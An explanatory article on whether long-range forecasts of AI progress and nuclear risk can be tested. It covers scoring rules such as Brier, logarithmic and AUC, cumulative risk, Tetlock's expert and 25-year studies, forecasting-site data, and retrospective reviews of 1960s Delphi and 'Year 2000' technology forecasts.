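# How predictable are long-range forecasts of AI progress and nuclear risk?

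## What makes a long-range forecast testable?

A long-range forecast is a statement about something ten or more years ahead. Governments use such forecasts when they order submarines or plan pensions, as do companies and foundations whose projects take decades. People have made many long-range forecasts about both artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons, such as when machines will match people at most kinds of work, which country will build a nuclear weapon next, and how likely a nuclear war is before the end of the century. AI forecasters have plenty of data because the systems change every year and researchers test them constantly. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so forecasters of nuclear war have almost no events to count.

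Long-range forecasts of AI progress and nuclear risk take a long time to test. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasters who in 1997 estimated the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Unless somebody uses one sooner, the 100-year estimate can't be checked until 2097. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked instead at old forecasts whose dates had passed. He did this for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy and found it "difficult to learn much of value" from them.

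### Dates, probabilities and scenarios

A date forecast names the year in which something will happen, for example a first crewed landing on Mars in 2040. It is wrong if the landing comes in 2035 or if 2040 ends without one. Nearly every date forecast fails by that strict standard, so a judge has to allow some margin and should set it before looking at the outcome. Judges can also mistake other forecasts for date forecasts. In a footnote to the earlier edition of his Open Philanthropy post *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Muehlhauser describes a study that treated every forecast as a claim that something would first occur in about a given year, which led to counterintuitive verdicts in many cases. A forecast such as "This device will be in use in 2000" would be true if the device arrived in 1980, but twenty years off if read as a date for its first use.

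A probability forecast gives the chance that something will happen, such as 30% by 2040. No single outcome can refute it unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%. A whole set of such forecasts can be shown to be wrong, however, because events she puts at 30% should happen about three times in ten.

A scenario is a story about how the future might go. Its author doesn't claim that it will happen, so nothing that happens can contradict it. It becomes testable when the author attaches a probability to it or predicts something observable along the way, and it is then a probability or date forecast with a story around it.

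Testing a forecast assumes that people will agree on what happened. Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will this country become a nuclear power?" fails because "nuclear power" is open to interpretation. They instead asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. Under that wording, Israel counts as a no because it has not declared its arsenal.

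For questions that are hard to handle this way, Muehlhauser describes a workaround in which the forecaster names a judge in advance and predicts the judge's verdict. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of low-energy nuclear reactions by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide the answer, and three named physicists would vote if those two disagreed. The drawback is that the forecaster has to predict the judges' psychology as well as the physics.

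### Scoring a set of forecasts

A question is resolved once its outcome is known. The most common measure of a forecast's accuracy is then the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

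Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks by "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of reporting what they thought. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would remove the temptation. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*. Her expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

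The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so she gets her lowest expected score by reporting the probability she believes. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that a score with this property is called "strictly proper". The property depends on squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21, against 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%. If the gap were not squared, she would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve her score.

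In an invented example, five forecasts are about whether each of five countries will open its first nuclear power station within ten years. Only countries A and C do.

| Country | Forecast | Opened one? | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Brier, "no change" (0%) | Brier, base rate (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | 0.04 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| B | 30% | no | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
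| C | 20% | yes | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| D | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| E | 10% | no | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Mean | | | 0.158 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The forecaster's score of 0.158 means little without a baseline, a simple rule that she must beat to show any skill. The "no change" rule assigns 0% to every country and scores 0.40. The base-rate rule assigns 40% to every country, the frequency of the event in the set, and scores 0.24. She beat both, with about a third less error than the base-rate rule.

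The base-rate rule has an unfair advantage, though, which Tetlock and colleagues point out in their own use of it: nobody knew at the start that the figure would be 40%. If the previous decade had suggested 20%, the same rule would have earned 0.28. Brier's original example has the same wrinkle. It rained on three of his ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 and a constant 20% would have scored 0.44, while the actual forecaster scored 0.19. (He added up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double those on the modern scale.)

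A Brier score mixes two qualities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to what happens than to what does not. The base-rate rule in the table is perfectly calibrated, since it says 40% and 40% happen, and it has no discrimination whatever. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a paper on machine-learning classifiers, gives this same case as a reason not to rely on the total score. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take the total apart. Group the forecasts by the probability stated, and then

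Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its forecasts that came true. Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the base rate, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, so it rises as a forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Five forecasts are far too few for this calculation, since only D and E share a group.

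The usual measure of discrimination alone is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of real events caught against the share of non-events that trigger false alarms, as the threshold for raising an alarm moves from strict to lax. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the area to radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. In their example, a reader who rated 109 CT scans achieved an AUC of 0.893.

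Their counting rule pairs each event with each non-event and gives 1 point if the event had the higher forecast, half a point for a tie and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the total points divided by the number of pairs. The five countries make six pairs. A outranks B, D and E, while C outranks D and E but not B, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Both baselines also score 0.5, because they give every country the same number and so every pair is a tie. AUC does not measure calibration. If the forecaster halved all her probabilities, her AUC would stay at 0.83, but her Brier score would worsen from 0.158 to 0.24.

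The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is again better. It treats ordinary mistakes much as the Brier score does and extreme ones far more harshly. The "no change" rule in the table gave 0% to two things that happened, and its logarithmic score is infinite. (Tetlock and colleagues avoid this by counting 0% as 1%.)

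The choice between Brier and logarithmic scoring matters a good deal for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives nuclear war a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the war happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Brier scores separate forecasters just as poorly when the catastrophe doesn't happen. If an event truly has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says "never" has an expected score of 0.0100. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic rule when the goal is to discourage people from missing catastrophes.

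No scoring rule can eliminate luck from a comparison of forecasters. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a forecaster whose probabilities are ten percentage points off on events that are really 50–50. This forecaster has a 16% chance of outscoring a rival who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay himself won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches. His rule of thumb requires a margin above 0.02 to identify the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky. Long-range studies seldom have 400 questions, and their questions are often not independent, since a single war or treaty can settle several at once.

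Short-range tournaments have enough questions to test forecasting skill. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament with hundreds of questions about world politics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it. At the end of each year, the project put the top 2% of its thousands of volunteers into elite groups and called them superforecasters, its researchers told Knowledge at Wharton. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, whereas their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Some of that accuracy may come from working in good teams. The bigger limitation is the lead time, the time between a forecast and the date it is about. The questions concerned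 events months to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Superforecasters were therefore selected for top accuracy on mostly short-range questions, which is no direct evidence of skill at forecasting ten or twenty-five years ahead.

### Turning a yearly risk into a risk per century

Estimates of nuclear risk often come as a chance per year, while the people who use them want the chance over a lifetime or a century. Cumulative risk is the chance that an event happens at least once within a period. If the risk in each year is *p*, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *T* years is that figure multiplied by itself *T* times. Whatever remains is the cumulative risk:

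$$1-(1-p)^T$$

At 1% a year this gives about 22% over 25 years and 63% over 100.

People tend to make one of two mistakes when they convert an annual risk into a risk over many years. Some add the annual risks, so 1% a year becomes 25% over 25 years and 100% over a century, as though war were certain. At 2% a year, the total for a century would be an impossible 200%. Adding is nearly accurate when the total is small. For example, 0.1% a year for 25 years comes to 2.5% by addition and 2.47% by the formula. Others average the annual risks and conclude that 1% a year means 1% over a century, when the correct figure is more than sixty times that. Tetlock and colleagues say the tendency to underestimate how fast risk builds up is well replicated.

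The formula also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that one year's result doesn't affect the next, which may not be true of real risks. Uncertainty about the yearly rate matters too. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. Her average is 1%, but her risk for the century is half of the 87% that a 2% yearly risk would give, or about 43%. A yearly risk known to be 1% would give 63%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about next year and disagree widely about the century without either having made a mistake.

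### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser wanted a large, varied collection of old long-range forecasts that someone could score with tools like these. He found a few retrospective studies, commissioned another, and identified seven obstacles to this work.

The most basic requirement is clear wording. A 1972 forecast said that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and anyone can compare that with the measurements. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. Nobody can tell, because the forecasters didn't explain how to judge it.

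Even a precisely worded forecast can't be tested if the data needed to check it are no longer available. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources to check this against, but they disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15.

Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, or used words like "likely" and "possibly", which different readers interpret very differently. If half of a person's predictions come true, their calibration is excellent if they gave each prediction a 50% chance (a Brier score of 0.25), but very poor if they gave each a 90% chance (0.41). Without a baseline, it is also hard to tell whether forecasters were skilled or just chose easy questions, such as Muehlhauser's example of whether the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten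 years.

Even for the most prominent long-range studies he looked at, he found no sign that anyone connected with the study or its funders ever went back to check the forecasts. Forecasters who don't expect their forecasts to be checked have less incentive to be careful. Hardly any studies were designed to show why one method did better than another. Without random assignment, a method may look good because better forecasters chose it.

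Muehlhauser's last obstacle is relevance, the one that better record-keeping can't remove. Tetlock's earlier research on expert judgment came closest to what he wanted, with carefully built questions and fixed answer options, but its questions were about elections, borders and defence budgets. A grantmaker's forecasts are hurried and vague by comparison, and some concern things that have never happened. It is a matter of judgment how far accuracy on Tetlock's questions carries over to a grantmaker's forecasts.

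The long wait for results is harder to overcome than the other obstacles to testing a forecast. Forecasters can already state a probability, name a data source and choose a baseline with almost no effort, but Muehlhauser's ideal would be a series of experiments planned in advance, each lasting at least ten years. Open Philanthropy decided to keep recording numerical forecasts about its own grants and to check them as they came due. Tetlock had started earlier. He asked forecasters 25-year questions about nuclear proliferation and borders in 1988 and 1997, and these could all be scored by 2022.

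## How fast does accuracy fall as the date recedes, and why?

Tetlock held his first forecasting tournament in 1984, according to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*. This work became the Expert Political Judgment project. His 2005 book of that name covers about 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics.

Each expert answered questions about four countries, two inside their speciality and two outside it. Most questions offered three possible futures. For example, the largest party in the legislature could lose that position, keep it or strengthen it after the next election. A longer-range version covered the election after that. Somebody who knew nothing could give each future a probability of one third, and Tetlock used this "dart-throwing chimp" as a baseline.

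Muehlhauser reproduces the main results in a note to his Open Philanthropy post. "Short" means one or two years, and "longer" usually means three to five. The non-experts, whom Tetlock called dilettantes, were specialists answering questions outside their field.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Average gap between stated and actual frequency | Discrimination | Variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
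| Experts, short | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, longer | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, longer | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

Discrimination here is the "resolution" term of the Brier score, which is zero for the chimp. The experts' discrimination fell by about a fifth between the short-range and longer-range questions. The non-experts' discrimination fell by less, and their calibration improved slightly.

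Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", though Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, points out that it stayed significantly above chance. In a later paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that individual forecasters beat chance "across the board", and they reject the common summary of the project that experts do no better than dart-throwing chimps beyond five years. The book had almost no evidence about longer periods, because only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due.

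The forecasts were poor at every lead time. Experts predicted only a sixth of the variation one or two years ahead, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Their small advantage over non-experts had disappeared in forecasts three to five years ahead. Tetlock's better statistical models beat even his best human forecasters by a wide margin.

### From a few months to a year

The Good Judgment Project collected far more forecasts over much shorter periods. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, analysed over 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, but its unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA includes a chart of AUC against lead time, which Muehlhauser reproduced with permission. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance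 and superforecasters did substantially better. Just before it closed, both groups were almost always right. Superforecasters were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125, so most of their improvement came in the last four months.

Muehlhauser says these results are compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but he adds that nobody can know. The flat part of the curve covers only 250 days, which is little basis for extrapolating to ten years.

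Intelligence analysts have done better still. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Their AUC was 0.94 and their mean Brier score was 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. They were no worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't at six months to a year than at under six months, and their main fault was underconfidence.

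Mandel and Barnes left out the fifth of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, but adding them back with partial scores worsened the Brier score only to 0.090. Their later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, drew on another 3,622 forecasts and found no evidence that easy topics explained the analysts' good results. The 2014 comparison covers forecasts only up to about a year ahead. A longer period also gives a predicted event more time to happen, which Mandel and Barnes compare to throwing at a larger dartboard.

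### Why longer questions can look easier

Suppose a website asks who will win an election next month and whether a country's population will pass 50 million in ten years. Forecasters improve on both questions as the date approaches. Their Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.16 by the day before the election, and from 0.06 to 0.01 by the final year of the population question. But if we pool the forecasts, the ten-year ones are more accurate than the one-month ones. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. It is a constant danger when comparing accuracy across time horizons, because people choose questions to suit the period and rarely ask, for example, what a country's population will be next week.

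In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav tested whether accuracy falls with lead time, using about 48,000 community forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook, both public forecasting sites. The numbers below are correlations between lead time and Brier score, so a positive number means that longer-range forecasts tended to be less accurate.

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
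|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Between questions | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Within the same question | earlier forecasts worse | earlier forecasts worse |

The first two rows are close to zero, and the Metaculus figure between questions could easily be due to chance. Only the comparison within questions holds difficulty constant, and it shows the expected decline in accuracy on both sites. The speed of the decline is unclear, because niplav's straight-line fits imply impossible Brier scores (above 1) at lead times of more than a year. The fits are good evidence only that accuracy falls as lead time grows.

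niplav also tried to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than chance. For the pooled PredictionBook forecasts the answer was 18 years with one type of curve and less than a day with another. For Metaculus it was 3.6 years or 75 days. Both curves assume that accuracy eventually decays to 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. A forecaster who knows a stable base rate need never do that badly. If 5% of countries in some group change their borders each decade, saying 5% every time earns about 0.05, whether the decade in question starts now or in thirty years. The thing that fades with distance is the ability to beat the base rate.

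*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (Dillon, 2021), a Rethink Priorities follow-up to niplav's analysis, found that users of Metaculus and PredictionBook overestimated how likely questions were to resolve "yes". The bias seemed to grow with the time to resolution.

Data from these sites can't show how accurate forecasts are ten years ahead. At least three-quarters of the forecasts on each site had lead times under a year, and a later analysis, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, found only eight Metaculus questions that could be scored five years before they resolved. On young sites, the long-range questions that have already resolved are also a skewed sample of those asked. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 nearly always resolves "yes" if it resolves early, because a "no" usually has to wait until 2040.

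### What makes error grow

Small surprises add up. If a quantity moves each year by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the forecast error after *T* years is

$$\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

A quantity that typically moves 2 points a year will be about 6 points from its starting value after ten years and 10 points after twenty-five. Errors in a growth rate grow faster because they compound. If a forecast underestimates growth by one percentage point a year, the actual level will be about 28% higher than expected after 25 years.

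Economists' models often understate this uncertainty. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six models on ten economic variables from many countries. In the 2023 version, the models' 68% intervals for interest rates usually contained the true value less than 68% of the time. The exception was the intervals for short-term rates from a random walk, which assumes that surprises accumulate as in the formula above.

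In some systems, small differences multiply. Suppose an error doubles every year. Halving the initial error then extends useful forecasts by only one year, and making it a thousand times smaller extends them by ten. Tetlock blamed this "butterfly" behaviour for the limits on political forecasting. However, the far future of such a system isn't always harder to predict than its near future. niplav's counterexample is a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its position a second after release is very hard to predict, but in an hour it will be hanging straight down.

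Path dependence is a different problem, in which early accidents become permanent. A technology may win because it gained users first and each user attracted more, even if a rival would have been better in the long run. Collins's *Why prediction is pointless* quotes Tetlock's account of this argument and of the traditional reply that foresight and material limits lead people to the same result whatever the accidents.

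Path dependence can make a long-range forecast worthless at first but fairly good later, as a simple model shows. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. A ball is repeatedly drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but at the start every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Once the urn holds 70 red and 30 blue balls, the final share will probably be within about five points of 70%.

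Historians disagree about how much of politics works like this. *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, a post on the blog Bet On It, argues that if Lenin had died in early 1917, his followers wouldn't have overthrown the Kerensky government and the Russian Civil War probably wouldn't have happened. It concedes that some other disaster might still have ruined Russia within a few more decades. On that view, a forecaster in 1916 could not have predicted the civil war, but might have done better at predicting whether Russia would suffer some catastrophe by 1950.

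Rare events make long-range forecasting harder when their sizes vary enormously. Suppose one disaster happens each year, and each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster ten times rarer. A disaster at least 100 times the minimum size then has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one is about 10% over a decade of records but 63% over the next century, and it would do at least as much harm as a hundred of the smallest disasters. Someone who extrapolates from the average of a quiet decade will therefore usually predict too little harm for the century, but the forecast will look accurate until a large disaster happens.

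### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a rain forecast, a forecast of war might affect whether the event happens. The forecast is self-defeating if people respond by removing the danger, and self-fulfilling if their response makes the event more likely, as when depositors hear that a bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money.

Let *q* be the published probability and *p*(*q*) the actual chance once people have reacted to it. A forecaster who wants to be right has to find a number for which

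$$p(q) = q$$

A forecaster can sometimes announce a risk that remains correct after people react to it. Suppose the risk is 40% if she forecasts 0%, and each ten points she adds to the forecast prompts enough precaution to lower the risk by three points. A forecast of 40% would be wrong because it would lower the risk to 28%, but a forecast of about 31% would be correct because the resulting risk would also be about 31%. At least one such number always exists when the true risk changes smoothly with the forecast.

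But governments often act only when a warning passes some threshold. Suppose the risk is 30%, and a government will cut it to 5% only if the published forecast is above 20%. Then no published forecast can be right, because a forecast of 20% or less leaves the risk at 30% and a higher one reduces it to 5%.

Scoring makes matters worse because it can penalize useful warnings. A forecaster who prompts the government to act by saying 30% will probably receive a Brier score of 0.09 when nothing happens. A colleague who privately wrote down 5% will receive a better score, 0.0025. Nobody can prove afterwards that the warning was useful without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

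People's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome, and this should matter more for forecasts of decades than of weeks because people have longer to react. It also depends on who can act on the forecast. Mandel and Barnes note that doctors treat the patients whose recovery they predict, whereas intelligence analysts don't make policy or intervene themselves, though their readers might. One remedy is to make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an event if a government imposes sanctions and the chance if it doesn't. These are also more useful to the government, but only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored.

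### Slow variables and regular causes

Some quantities are easier to forecast far ahead because they change slowly or are largely determined already. Everyone who will be 60 in thirty years is already alive, and death rates change slowly, so a country can estimate its future number of pensioners quite well. Tetlock and colleagues chose "slow-motion variables" with low base rates of change for their 25-year study to give forecasters a fair chance of being accurate. But accuracy on such variables can overstate a forecaster's skill, since always predicting "no change" will also do well.

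The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues in *What is predictable?* (2024), a commentary on the 25-year study, that predictability depends on how regular the causes are. Non-experts also get the answer right when causes are very regular, and nobody does when they are too irregular. Expertise helps most between these extremes, where there is a pattern that outsiders don't know.

Regular causes can even make the long run easier to predict than the short run. Treisman found a strong relationship between a country's income and its chances of becoming or staying democratic over 10 to 20 years, but not necessarily over shorter periods. His explanation is that development has its effect when something disruptive happens, such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or simply a change of leader. Suppose a suitable change of leader has a 10% chance each year and brings democracy to rich autocracies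 but never to poor ones. The chance of democracy within a year is then 10% for a rich autocracy and zero for a poor one. Within twenty years the chances are 88% and zero, so the difference between the two countries is much easier to see, even though the date of any change is still unpredictable.

Treisman also uses causal regularity to explain why specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can list them, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues agree that the scores fit this explanation. The specialists' AUC on proliferation slipped only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while accuracy on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, offers the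 simpler explanation that proliferation is so technical that a well-informed amateur will almost certainly miss something important.

The evidence for Treisman's theory is still weak. He was explaining results he already knew, which covered only two subjects, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that the specialists' win could be due to chance. A test full of easy questions, such as whether Norway will build a nuclear weapon, would also make generalists look as good as specialists.

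Nobody can describe a future discovery in full, since anyone who could would already have made it. But a forecaster can still put a probability on a discovery without knowing its details, and plenty of things, such as the number of pensioners in 2050, barely depend on new discoveries. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge affects the course of history and that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. His argument therefore rules out some long-range forecasts, but not all of them. In *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, two speakers from GeoVane say they increasingly agree with Popper, and predict that humans will prove unable to make accurate, repeatable long-term predictions on any subject.

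The proliferation forecasts show that some things can be predicted 25 years ahead. They provide little evidence about much longer periods, and Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's post sensibly objected that whether long-range forecasting is feasible depends on what is being forecast.

That explanation can't be proved wrong, however, if people call a variable irregular only after they have failed to predict it, so someone has to rate the regularity of each question in advance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing the idea in a new tournament running from 2024 to 2049. They would give some non-experts a checklist of the steps towards a nuclear weapon, with questions such as whether a state has the technology and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. If the explanation is right, a checklist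 should bring non-experts closer to the specialists' accuracy on proliferation and help them much less on borders.

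## How well did the technology forecasts of the 1960s to 1990s turn out?

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers wrote hundreds of forecasts for 1984, 2000 and other dates that have now passed. Reviewers have since scored them and found success rates ranging from under a fifth to about four-fifths. Some of that spread reflects real differences between subjects and methods, but much of it comes from how the reviewers defined success.

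### The Delphi panels of 1964

RAND, a research organization set up to advise the US Air Force, dates the Delphi technique to its own work in the late 1940s. The technique is meant to get a group view from experts without face-to-face argument. According to *Delphi* (2016), an introduction to the method, the first published Delphi study was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964).

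Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer set up six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people and 82 replied, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. They sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart, and 14 or 15 members typically answered each one.

The science panel, for example, began by listing breakthroughs that its members thought the world needed and could achieve within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer cut the list to 49. In the second round, each member divided 100% probability among a series of time periods for each breakthrough, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which that member gave it an even chance of happening. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the third round, they told the panel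 where it broadly agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, everyone saw a summary of those reasons and could answer again. Nobody knew who had made which argument, so a famous name or a good speaking voice could not influence the answers.

Gordon and Helmer's panel sometimes changed its answers a lot between rounds. Its median date for the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to change people's personalities was 2050 in the second round, 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, and the range covering the middle half of the answers shrank from 66 years to 20. Across repeated questions, the final range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original. Closer agreement didn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. Gordon and Helmer also couldn't say how much of the narrowing came from panel members learning from each other, because they had reworded some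 questions between rounds and the panel's membership had changed.

Automation and war went to different experts. The table compares some of the answers with what happened.

| Panel | Forecast | Median answer (middle half) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Air traffic control tracks all aircraft | 1974 (1970–77) | No. An airliner could still vanish over the Indian Ocean in 2014 |
| Automation | Managers widely use automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–97) | Depends on what counts as automatic |
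| Automation | A machine understands printed IQ tests and scores over 150 | 1990 (1984–2000) | Not by 2000 |
| War prevention | Another major war within 10 years | 10% | No world war |
| War prevention | Another major war within 25 years | 25% | No world war |
| Science | Controlled nuclear fusion supplies power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No |
| Science | Doctors can correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | Yes, with the first clear successes around 2000 |
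| Population | World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | 6.1 billion |

The IQ machine forecast began as a question about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, one of many early predictions about machines matching or surpassing people. Rewording the question made the answers converge on 1990, which was wrong. The gene forecast was much more accurate. A minority of the science panel expected the gene advance to come later or never, because they thought doctors would have to intervene in the embryo.

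Extrapolating past growth would have beaten the population panel's forecast. The panel's members knew they were predicting much slower growth than in the past. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in the early 1960s, would have produced a world population of about 6.4 billion in 2000. That is 0.3 billion too high, whereas the panel's forecast was a billion too low.

The war panel's answers are harder to assess. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.06, but both forecasts are about the same major war, which did not happen, and a forecast of 1% would have scored even better. (One passage of the report gives the 25-year median as 20%.) The scores also depend on what counts as a "major war". Gordon and Helmer describe it in one place as a third world war. A judge who counted the Vietnam War would have to score both forecasts as if the event had happened.

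The panel's estimates of this risk also changed with the news. Members gave their odds in June 1963 and again in January 1964. Between the two surveys, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Nobody who answered both times raised their ten-year estimate, and the typical person cut it by a fifth. The panel was also optimistic about prevention. When members were asked to assume that governments vigorously pursued the measures each of them favoured, the group's median estimate of the ten-year risk fell by 75%. That figure overstates how much members' opinions changed, because the typical member cut their own estimate by only 25%.

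Gordon and Helmer made no claims for the reliability of the forecasts. They thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for a specific date for things that develop gradually. They also found that the middle half of the experts' answers covered, on average, about as many years as the forecast looked ahead. For something with a median forecast of 2000, that meant a range of about 1988 to 2024, with a quarter of the panel outside it on either side.

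### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed Albright's exercise in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* and found the method reasonable.

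Albright's judges worked independently and gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 something that might still happen. A 4 meant the forecast was wrong, and a 5 meant it made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

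That test is stricter than it looks. If seven judges gave a forecast 2 and the eighth gave it 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail, unless one of the other judges thought it remarkable. The scale also mixes whether a forecast came true with whether it was clever. Judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and they agreed least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

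The top four forecasts included business use of computers, cheap worldwide communication and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. Two of the bottom four were about human hibernation, and the other two were about mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were good and timely, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

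Muehlhauser's main complaint is the lack of a baseline. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 on the same 100 innovations, so it is hard to know whether 45% was impressive. Business use of computers, for example, was not a daring forecast, because many large companies already had a computer.

Their confidence is easier to criticize. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each of their 100 innovations by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. That could mean they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen, or just that they thought 90–95 of them were likely. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities between 17% and 83%. Each of the first 100 should therefore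 have had a probability above 83%.

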